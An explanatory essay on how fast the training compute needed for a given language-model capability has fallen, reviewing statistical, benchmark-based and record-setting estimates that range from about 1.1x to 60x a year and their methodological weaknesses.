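# The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency in language models, and how investment and AI labour affect it

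## What algorithmic efficiency is and why its growth rate matters

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The usual measure of the work of training one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For common designs, this is roughly six times the number of adjustable parameters times the number of text fragments (tokens) in the training data, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of research on advanced AI.

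How good a model is depends on more than its training compute. A developer who filters the training text better, or finds a better network design, gets a better model from the same number of operations. The Safety Report gives the example of GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 but scores higher on a range of tests.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. Its growth is called algorithmic progress, though it includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. The paper's simple example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019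 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

### The shifting curve and effective compute

Picture a graph with capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Models that share a recipe (the same algorithms and data) but differ in size fall close to a rising straight line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the line as

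C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the slope and b stands for the quality of the recipe. A better method raises b by some amount Δb, which moves the whole line to the left. The old level of capability now takes less compute, by a factor of exp(Δb/k), and that factor is the efficiency gain.

If an improved method triples algorithmic efficiency, a developer can train a model as good as the old one with a third of the compute, or use the same compute to train a model as good as the old method would have produced with three times as much. Researchers therefore use the term effective compute for training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the improved method amounts to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

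Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this multiplication for the largest AI experiments of 2012 to 2018. Physical compute had grown 300,000-fold and they estimated a 25-fold efficiency gain, for a combined increase of 7.5 million-fold, though they were unsure how well the 25-fold figure represented AI as a whole. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, multiplied a roughly million-fold rise in physical compute since 2014 by a 22,000-fold efficiency gain to get a combined increase of 22 billion-fold. They rightly called this a naive extrapolation, since they did not directly observe an efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

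All of this assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, so that a method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Some methods change the slope of the line, so the proportion they save depends on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of past progress came from such methods. If so, an efficiency gain is only meaningful together with the amount of compute at which it was measured.

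### Doubling times and compounding

Some authors give the rate as a doubling time and others as a yearly factor. A doubling time of T months equals a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, and a yearly factor of g equals a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. Economists often use the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, in "log points" a year, so 3x a year is 1.10 log points and 10x is 2.30.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Doubling time | Total gain after four years |
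| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5x a year | 20.5 months | about 5x |
| 3x a year | 7.6 months | 81x |
| 10x a year | 3.6 months | 10,000x |
| 60x a year | 2.0 months | about 13 million x |

Serious estimates cover this whole range, and the last column shows why the disagreement matters. In the 3x example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. Extending this example to four years gives about 2,000 chips at 1.5x a year, about 120 at 3x, and one at 10x.

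If the higher estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency are right, governments will have trouble regulating AI by the size of training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year, points out that governments would have to keep lowering a legal threshold set in FLOP to catch the same dangerous capability, and that the training would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If one consumer graphics card were enough, controlling AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

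Forecasts of the leading models also depend on this rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates the yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger hardware investment and 3 for better algorithms. It rounds the product, 11.25, down to a "conservative" tenfold. The product would be 5.6 if the factor for algorithms were 1.5, and 37.5 if it were 10.

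The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency matters most in the debate about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or chips because AI systems do the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled this process and ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth produced such an acceleration, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Knowing the efficiency growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Tadepalli warns against reading the share of runs as a probability, and the model leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments. The ranking of the inputs is still informative, even for someone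 who distrusts the model's overall result.

### Training or running, catching up or leading

The rate in Tadepalli's model is primarily the growth rate of *inference* efficiency, which differs slightly from the rate defined above. Training compute is used to create a model, and inference compute is used to run the finished model. Inference efficiency is the useful output per unit of inference compute. It matters for automated research because it determines how much work AI systems can do with a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli's main source gives an estimate, based on the prices of openly available models, that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell about 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for better hardware. Because this estimate rests on few models and a short period, he pools it with three estimates of training efficiency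 growth to get a combined rate of about 2.5x a year.

Training efficiency and inference efficiency are easy to confuse. The Safety Report calls a model more efficient if it needs less training *or* inference compute for the same performance, but a method can improve one and worsen the other. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do better on hard problems but use more compute each time someone runs them. Anyone who looks only at training compute will credit the higher scores to algorithmic progress and miss the added inference compute.

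The words "a given capability" can refer to a capability that some model has already reached or to a new one. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability, and it determines how soon a developer with a smaller budget can follow the leader. Frontier progress is the gain that helps the largest training runs reach capabilities no model has had before. The two may move together, since a better architecture or cleaner data should help both.

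In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually larger, "teacher". An early example was DistilBERT, a small version of the language model BERT. According to a post in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. That looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold, but the usual accounting includes only the student's compute and ignores the teacher's, without which the student could not exist. The Safety Report concludes that distillation can spread existing capabilities quickly but cannot directly advance the state of the art. The Epoch AI post explains that distillation also undermines the idea of effective compute. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets others match that model with less compute, but it does not make another 10²⁵ FLOP run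 any better than the first.

The estimate depends on the choice of models, even when distilled models are excluded. Ho and colleagues estimated about 6x a year from models that set capability records, and about 9x from models with the best recipe of their time (the highest b in the equation above), whether or not those models were the most capable. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 1x to 50x for the first and 3x to 40x for the second, so I would not draw conclusions from the difference between them.

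### Two measures of capability

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on this scale and GPT-5 has 150, but only the differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

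*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works unattended. METR, an evaluation non-profit, posts its results on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which marks values above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

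When the ECI began, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Neither measure includes compute, so calculating a rate of algorithmic progress from either also requires each model's training compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain.

### What goes in, and what remains to explain

Cunningham and colleagues divide the research effort behind algorithmic progress into three inputs: human researchers, experiment compute and research inference compute. Developers use experiment compute for trial runs that do not produce a released model. By one estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, such runs took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. Research inference compute, the newest input, is used to run AI systems that do research work, and the paper found no public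 data on it.

The main questions are how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, what caused the growth, and whether those causes will last.

The closest thing to an official estimate of the growth rate is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which gives roughly 2x to 6x a year. Over four years, that compounds to between 16x and about 1,300x. The 2025 edition gave a single figure of 3x. The newer range rests on one 2024 study and is consistent with the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found, whose 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months converts to between 1.8x and 6.3x a year. Their data stop in 2023, before reasoning models. The Epoch AI post, which tries to cover all stages of training, gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though its author says the guess might change from one day to the next.

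The causes of this progress are harder to identify, because research staff, experiment compute and the size of training runs all grew quickly over the same years. Steady progress in that period could reflect a steady supply of ideas, but it could equally reflect a rapidly growing effort to find them, or larger training runs that got more out of a few old ideas.

Whether the rate will last depends on which of these it was. The Safety Report projects that the 2x to 6x rate will continue to 2030. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If progress in algorithms needs ever more chips and researchers, slower growth in the supply of either will eventually slow it, unless AI systems can make up the difference.

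## Statistical estimates from past language models

Most published growth rates come from the same kind of study. Researchers record the size, training data, date and score of existing models, then fit an equation that divides the improvement between extra compute and everything else. The method costs little because it requires no training, and it can cover a decade. Its weakness is that the two contributions are hard to separate, because the data don't come from an experiment. Developers chose how much compute to use, and later developers nearly always chose more.

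The eight-month halving time comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which is the historical baseline for this work. The study's method originated in an earlier study of image-recognition models by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who also worked on the language-model paper.

### A scaling law with a calendar term

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss measures how poorly those probabilities match real text. Lower is better. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a scaling law, known as the Chinchilla law, that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text:

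L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A and B are constants, and the exponents α and β determine how fast the loss falls as N and D grow.

This law describes a single recipe. To allow for better recipes, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with time even when the real ones stay the same:

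N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference year. The two growth rates are α′ for parameters and β′ for data. If β′ is 0.5, a billion tokens do as much for a model as 1.65 billion tokens did a year earlier. After substituting these into the scaling law, and dropping E because their data could not pin it down, they had the equation they fitted:

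L = (A/N^α_param) · exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β_data) · exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

The exponents α_param and β_data play the same role as α and β before. The new coefficients, α_year and β_year, are the yearly rates at which each part of the loss shrinks when model size and data are held fixed. Dividing each yearly coefficient by its exponent gives the rate at which the required parameters or data fall each year for the same loss. These rates are α′ = α_year/α_param and β′ = β_year/β_data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at a yearly rate of α′ + β′ and doubles every ln 2 / (α′ + β′) years.

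The fitted values give about 0.06 log points a year for parameters (0.004/0.068) and 0.90 for data (0.036/0.040). The total of 0.96 log points is equivalent to 2.6x a year, or a doubling time of 8.7 months. The published median of 8.4 months (2.7x a year) differs slightly because it comes from refitting the equation to many resampled versions of the data.

The split between parameters and data is not reliable, although on these numbers almost all the progress came from learning more from each token. Neither yearly coefficient alone is statistically different from zero. When a resampled data set raises one, it lowers the other, and only the combined rate is stable. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, later wrote in an Epoch AI post that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated gain to parameters.

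Another method is to choose one level of performance and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. An appendix to the 2024 paper reports halving times of 5.9 months for the performance of GPT-2 and 14.9 months for that of Megatron-LM, another 2019 model. Fitting a scaling law avoids this choice by averaging over all levels of performance. However, Ho notes in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that fitting one requires a lot of data, which is scarce, and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

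### The 2024 result and its revised interval

Ho and colleagues gathered data on more than 400 models from some 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, had all the information needed for the equation. The score was perplexity, a simple transformation of the loss, on three standard text collections: the older Penn Treebank and two drawn from Wikipedia.

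Most of these models were small by current standards, and more than half did not use the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Of the models with known training compute, around 80% used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Today's largest runs use about 10,000 times as much compute as the top of that range.

The team tried around 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in those models and gave the 8.4-month doubling time, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, so the choice of equation adds considerable uncertainty that the first interval leaves out. Some versions let the exponents change over time, which would make the efficiency gain depend on scale.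 These predicted almost as well as the preferred version, so the data could not settle whether the gain depends on scale.

The paper's total gain of 22,000x between 2014 and 2023 is based on the pooled estimate. Doubling every 8.4 months would instead give about 7,400x over those nine years, so two defensible versions of the same analysis differ threefold by the end of the period.

The team also tested whether the pace of progress had changed by fitting separate rates before and after various cutoff years. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, but other cutoffs showed little difference, and the test was too weak to detect a modest change. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. It excludes anything developers do afterwards, such as fine-tuning or reasoning training.

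In his February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho keeps the central estimate of about 3x a year but, using updated data, widens the 95% interval to 1.5x to 64x. This corresponds to doubling times of two to about 20 months. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, had also found a bug in the original code, but fixing it barely changed the numbers.

### Capability scores and time horizons

Perplexity on Wikipedia articles is a long way from what people use language models for. Two later papers use broader measures of capability.

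In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues built a common scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and they estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best score rose by 0.55 a year.

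They then applied the line C = k log F + b. To find the slope k, they compared models that share a recipe but differ in training compute. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models each. The average slope was 0.168. They used this k to calculate the recipe quality b of every other model, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time. This gives an efficiency gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

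Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make a similar calculation in an appendix, with METR's time horizon as the measure of capability. Their main subject is what slower growth in compute would do to AI progress, but their model also implies a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency:

growth of efficiency = (growth of time horizon ÷ elasticity) − growth of training compute

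The elasticity is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the recipe stays the same. The estimate of about 0.45 comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Dividing the growth of the time horizon by this elasticity gives the growth in effective compute that would explain it. Subtracting the growth in actual compute leaves algorithmic progress, estimated at 1.265 log points a year, or about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2x to 37x.

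This estimate covers some post-training and measures something closer to useful work, which the authors count as advantages over the 2024 study. They also warn that the elasticity is based on only two model families. For Qwen, they inferred time horizons from benchmark scores, and METR's tasks were run on the Llama models less carefully than usual. The estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the elasticity. Because the time horizon doubled about every seven months in their data, an elasticity of 0.35 instead of 0.45 would raise the estimate from 3.5x to nearly 8x a year.

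### Compute and time rose together

Both papers take the slope from model families because newer models have both better recipes and more compute, and every estimate of this kind has to separate the two effects. If compute had grown at exactly the same rate for every developer, no statistical method could do this, because the release date would predict compute perfectly.

The Rosetta Stone estimate depends heavily on how progress is divided between compute and better recipes. Training compute for leading models grew 4x to 5x a year, by an estimate that Whitfill and colleagues cite. At 4.5x a year and a slope of 0.168, compute growth explains 0.168 × ln 4.5 = 0.25 of the yearly rise of 0.55 in the best score. Better recipes explain the other 0.30, which gives the 6x above. With a slope of 0.12, compute explains only 0.18 and recipes must explain 0.37. Each unit of capability also takes more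 compute to gain when the slope is lower, so the estimated rate rises to about 22x a year. With a slope of 0.22, it falls to 2.7x.

Ho and colleagues tried several ways of finding the slope, and their published results follow this pattern closely.

| Source of the slope | Slope k | Growth in efficiency among the most capable models | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA family | 0.18 | 5x a year | 2x to 10x |
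| LLaMA 2 family | 0.20 | 4x a year | 1x to 10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 family | 0.12 | 20x a year | 7x to 50x |
| All models, ignoring dates | 0.22 | 2.7x a year | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| All models, one regression on compute and date | about 0.12 (implied) | 20x a year | 7x to 40x |

(The regression in the last row covers all models with compute data, including those that were not the most capable of their time.)

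The slope of 0.22 is probably too high because the line is fitted to all models regardless of date. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the slope reflects the effects of both. The 2.7x estimate is therefore probably too low.

The ordinary least squares regression in the last row includes the date as a separate variable. It can separate the effects of compute and date only if the data include models that used unusually much or little compute for their year. Erdil and Besiroglu faced the same difficulty with image recognition in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. In an online discussion of the paper, they agreed that separating the two effects depends on such models and said that more of them would help a great deal. Training some for this purpose would not fully solve the problem, because methods designed for large models often do worse than older methods at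 small scale.

Slopes from model families avoid the problem in principle, since the recipe is the same within a family. In practice, few families are available, and their slopes differ. The LLaMA 3.1 slope alone raises the estimate from about 4x or 5x to 20x, and Ho and colleagues distrust it but found no good reason to leave it out. That slope may be too low, which would make the estimated growth rate too high, because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, as Whitfill and colleagues note. The larger models therefore got less data per parameter than they should have, and the extra compute added less capability than it could have. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this in their own data, a single straight line fitted better.

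Ho and colleagues also checked their estimate without using a slope, by looking for later models that reached an earlier model's capability with less compute. The median efficiency gain was 10x a year, but individual results ranged from 2x to 400x, and they consider this method less reliable than their main one.

### The assumption of equal software

The 2024 equation also assumes that recipe quality depends only on the date, so two models published on the same day have equally good algorithms and data, whoever trained them. This can't be true. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that it would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than a university.

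Unequal software would do little harm if it were unrelated to compute. The estimates would be noisier but right on average. Whitfill's objection is that developers know roughly how good their methods are, from small experiments, before they decide how large a model to train. He works through a simplified case with only the data term of the scaling law:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

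The new term ε is how far a developer's recipe is ahead of the trend for that date, with negative values meaning it is behind. Researchers can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without it. The rate they want is β_year/β.

If developers with better training methods also use more data, perhaps because the best-funded companies do both well, their models have a low loss for both reasons, but the fit attributes all of it to the data. The estimate of β is then too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. The opposite could also happen. A company with much better methods can beat its competitors with a modest training run and has little reason to pay for a larger one, while a company with poor methods has to compensate with scale. Data then looks less useful than it is, and the estimated rate of progress is too high. Whitfill does not claim to know which effect is stronger.

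To see how large the error could be, he simulated losses for the actual dates and dataset sizes in the 2024 study, with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The usual method gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between recipe quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much recipe quality varies between developers, which he had to assume.

Whitfill compares the 2024 study's estimate of β, 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 found in experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, where this bias cannot arise. Since β is in the denominator of the growth rate, he suggests as a "first-pass" estimate that the study overstates algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. Dividing the growth rate in log points by nine would reduce the yearly efficiency gain from 2.7x to about 1.12x, and efficiency would take more than six years to double.

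There is good reason to doubt the ninefold figure, because something other than selection may explain the gap between the exponents. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the size of the models in their data. Most of those models fall in a range of compute where the Chinchilla law and an older scaling law with a much smaller exponent have similar slopes, so the two laws are hard to distinguish using these data. Whitfill acknowledges this explanation and says the two sets of results could differ for many reasons besides selection.

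His own equations give another reason. The errors in β and β_year are linked, because the two terms together must still match the fall in loss over time. If β is 0.37 rather than 0.04, the data term explains more of that fall and the calendar term must explain less. β_year would then be 0.036 minus 0.33 times the yearly growth of datasets in log points, which is negative if datasets grow by more than about 12% a year. They almost certainly grew faster than that, since training compute doubled about every six months in this period. Taken literally, the correction would mean that algorithms got worse over the decade. Selection bias therefore can't explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37, and comparing the exponents does not give a usable estimate of the bias.

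The general objection still holds. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho calls the equal-software assumption "clearly false" and Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He does not try to correct the estimate, but he still makes the weaker claim that efficiency grows severalfold a year, because other kinds of evidence support it. Whitfill recommends experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or else a natural experiment in which something changed developers' compute but not their methods. Nobody seems to have found such a natural experiment yet.

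### Allowing for differences between developers

A more modest remedy is to let each developer have its own level of efficiency. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are openly available models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and adjusted the scores for guessing. They left out reasoning models because their data do not include the compute these models use while answering.

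The regression explains each model's score by its training compute, its release period, its developer, and a remainder particular to the model. The release period captures shared progress, meaning improvements that reach the whole field. The developer term captures what the paper calls "secret sauce", which could be private data, better engineering or access to a strong teacher model. Dividing any of these effects by the effect of compute turns it into a multiple of compute.

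Shared progress was 7.5x between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). The midpoints of these periods are about 19.5 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5x a year. This rate is close to the estimates from perplexity and time horizons, even though the regression no longer assumes that all developers have equal software. On a harder mathematics test, shared progress was 11x, or about 4.4x a year.

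The agreement is less solid than it looks, because the gain was not steady. The coefficient for the regression's middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, is already slightly higher than the last period's, so all the measured progress happened between the first and second periods. The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Among the 122 models from major developers, the coefficients imply a shared gain of only 2.2x, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. Among the larger half of those models, the implied gain is about 50x. A yearly rate of 3.5x is a reasonable central figure from this paper, but it should carry a very wide interval.

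Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Within a single company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to reach the same score. Some of these differences probably come from the same accounting effect as in distillation, since Microsoft's Phi models learned from large amounts of text written by other models. Still, gaps this large make the assumption of equal software look very poor. Part of Whitfill's objection also still applies, because the regression corrects only for each company's average efficiency, and the remaining 41-fold variation could be related to compute.

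Compute contributed far more than efficiency to the rise in the top score. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used close to 5,000 times as much training compute. By the study's calculation, this increase alone would have raised the top score by more than it actually rose. Shared progress and company advantages added a little, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which offset part of the total gain.

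The 5,000x figure needs some caution. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, and the authors relied on a website's estimates for large proprietary models, which they describe as very uncertain. An estimate that is too high would exaggerate the growth in compute and make GPT-4.5 look inefficient, as it did in the regression. The starting point, Llama 2 70B, is also low, since OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. Compute at the actual frontier must have grown much less than 5,000-fold. When the authors removed the 16 models with outside estimates, scaling was still the main source of improvement in the top models.

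Efficiency gains were much more visible among small models. In early 2023, Google's Flan-UL2 was the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% after the adjustment for guessing. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B passed that score with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to that reduction. So when a comparison follows the most efficient model at each date, a large part of what looks like general progress can come from a developer's private methods.

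### A best guess of 10x a year

The central estimates so far are about 3x, 3.5x, 3.5x and 6x a year, though alternative methods give figures as high as 20x. Ho's best guess of 10x a year, from his post for Epoch AI, is higher mainly because it covers a wider range of training. The 2024 study leaves out post-training entirely, and the later ones capture only part of it, because developers publish little about the compute it takes. Much of the recent improvement came from post-training. An analysis by Ho and Arden Berg found that early reasoning models' gains on difficult science and mathematics questions were equivalent to using roughly ten times more compute. Ho also notes that capabilities kept improving over the past year although training compute grew little.

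He bases the weaker claim, that efficiency improves severalfold each year, on several kinds of evidence. Statistical models and direct comparisons of language models both give fast rates, and some direct comparisons give much faster ones, of 16x to 60x a year. Figures from AI companies agree, though Anthropic's figure of 3x a year for post-training is an informal estimate given without reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier but scores far higher on MMLU, the older version of the knowledge test. This improvement implies a rate of 2x to 5x a year.

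These studies are less independent of one another than Ho's argument requires. They draw on overlapping sets of public models and often use the same compute estimates, and in all of them developers chose their own compute. Many also use benchmarks that developers may train for, which Ho thinks should lower the estimates somewhat. The case for "several times a year" is reasonably good, but going from there to 10x relies on a judgement about post-training, for which there are hardly any public data.

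Ho has his own doubts about such a high rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's training recipe should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two models use broadly similar algorithms, and he finds it hard to believe that new algorithms alone could account for a gain that large. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by other models, and some from a few older methods that save more compute as training runs grow. He isn't sure that either explanation accounts for a factor of a million.

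## Estimates from the cheapest model at each capability level

Some of the studies above checked their results by measuring how quickly the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability level fell. Researchers who use this as their main method take the models that reached the level and keep each one that used less training compute than all earlier ones. They then fit a line to the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates. The line's downward slope is the rate at which the required compute falls.

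In September 2024, for example, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that it had trained on 18 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, or about 8.6 × 10²⁴ with a tenth added for post-training. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B followed about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, and it took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. It did better than Qwen2.5-72B on the tests with an eleventh of the compute, which is equivalent to about a 47-fold reduction in compute per year.

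The newer model is a reasoning model, so a higher running cost offsets part of the saving in training. It generated about 60 million tokens to complete a set of tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, at an estimated cost of $38 instead of $3.40. But longer answers can't explain the whole saving, because the two models were already very close in capability before post-training.

### A range of 16x to 60x a year

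The example comes from Aaron Scher, who applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, leaving out the least certain estimates. He measured capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averaged ten benchmarks at the time, and he fitted a separate line at each five-point step.

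| Score to reach | First and last record | Models on the line | Weight | Fall in required compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 7 | 5 | 16x a year |
| 10 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 3 | 5 | 70x |
| 15 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 6 | 8 | 11x |
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8 | 9 | 9x |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | 9 | 210x |
| 30 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 5 | 8 | 17x |
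| 35 | January to September 2025 | 5 | 8 | 26x |
| 40 | January to September 2025 | 6 | 8 | 16x |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 6 | 8 | 30,000x |
| 50 | August to September 2025 | 2 | 0 | 2x |
| 55 | August to September 2025 | 2 | 0 | 11x |
| 60 | August to September 2025 | 2 | 0 | 6x |

Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to the top capability levels, where only two models had set records. The weighted average of the slopes is 57x a year, which he rounds to 60x. The median slope is 16x a year.

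Most of the gap between these two figures comes from the 45-point level. Without it, the weighted average falls to 25x, and without the 25-point level as well, it falls to 17x, close to the median. Equal weights for all twelve levels would give 30x. The 45-point line covers only seven months and starts with Grok 3, a model on which xAI used an unusually large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth as much. Algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week, so the median summarizes these data better than the weighted average.

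Other choices affect the result less. Using only the most certain compute estimates gives a weighted average of 47x and a median of 13x. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

### Objections to the lines

In an online discussion of the study, one critic suspected that the high figures came from two inefficient models, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Many people believe that both companies used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. If so, later developers could easily match these models with less. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic withdrew the claim but thought the fall in the average was large, given that it was probably due to Grok 3 alone.

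The critic also argued that a method whose results range from 2x to 30,000x can't be reliable. This objection is harder to answer, because each line is based on only two to eight models, and removing one can change the estimate drastically. At 10 points, only three models set records, and leaving one out gives estimates from 1.2x to 10 million x a year, depending on which is removed. Scher replied that he isn't confident in any particular number either, but that even the lower results are mostly above the 3x a year he used to believe.

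Errors in the compute estimates probably make the lines too steep. The method uses the lowest figure at each level, so a model is likely to set a record if Epoch AI has underestimated its compute, and usually won't if Epoch AI has overestimated it. This bias grows as models are added, because each new record is the lowest of a larger number of noisy figures. In early versions of the study, a couple of wrong database entries raised the estimate to about 200x.

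Many closed models are missing because their developers don't publish enough for a good compute estimate. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3 and plausibly reached the same level with less compute. If o1 had been in the data, Grok 3 would not have set a record and the 45-point line would be less steep. At the bottom of the scale, GPT-3.5 Turbo came out before GPT-4 and scored 8, but it has no compute estimate, so GPT-4 counts as the first model to score 5. Both omissions raise the estimate. Scher's critic nonetheless expected that leaving out closed models lowers it on balance, so the net effect is unclear.

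Newer models also have an advantage on the benchmarks because their developers are more likely to have trained for them, and the questions have had longer to leak into training data. The index also gave a lot of weight to newer types of task, such as using software tools, that almost nobody was training models for in 2023. Scher accepts these limitations. He is less worried about the extra inference compute that reasoning models use, because most tasks have a small absolute cost, but his critic thinks the cost does matter for the hardest economically useful tasks.

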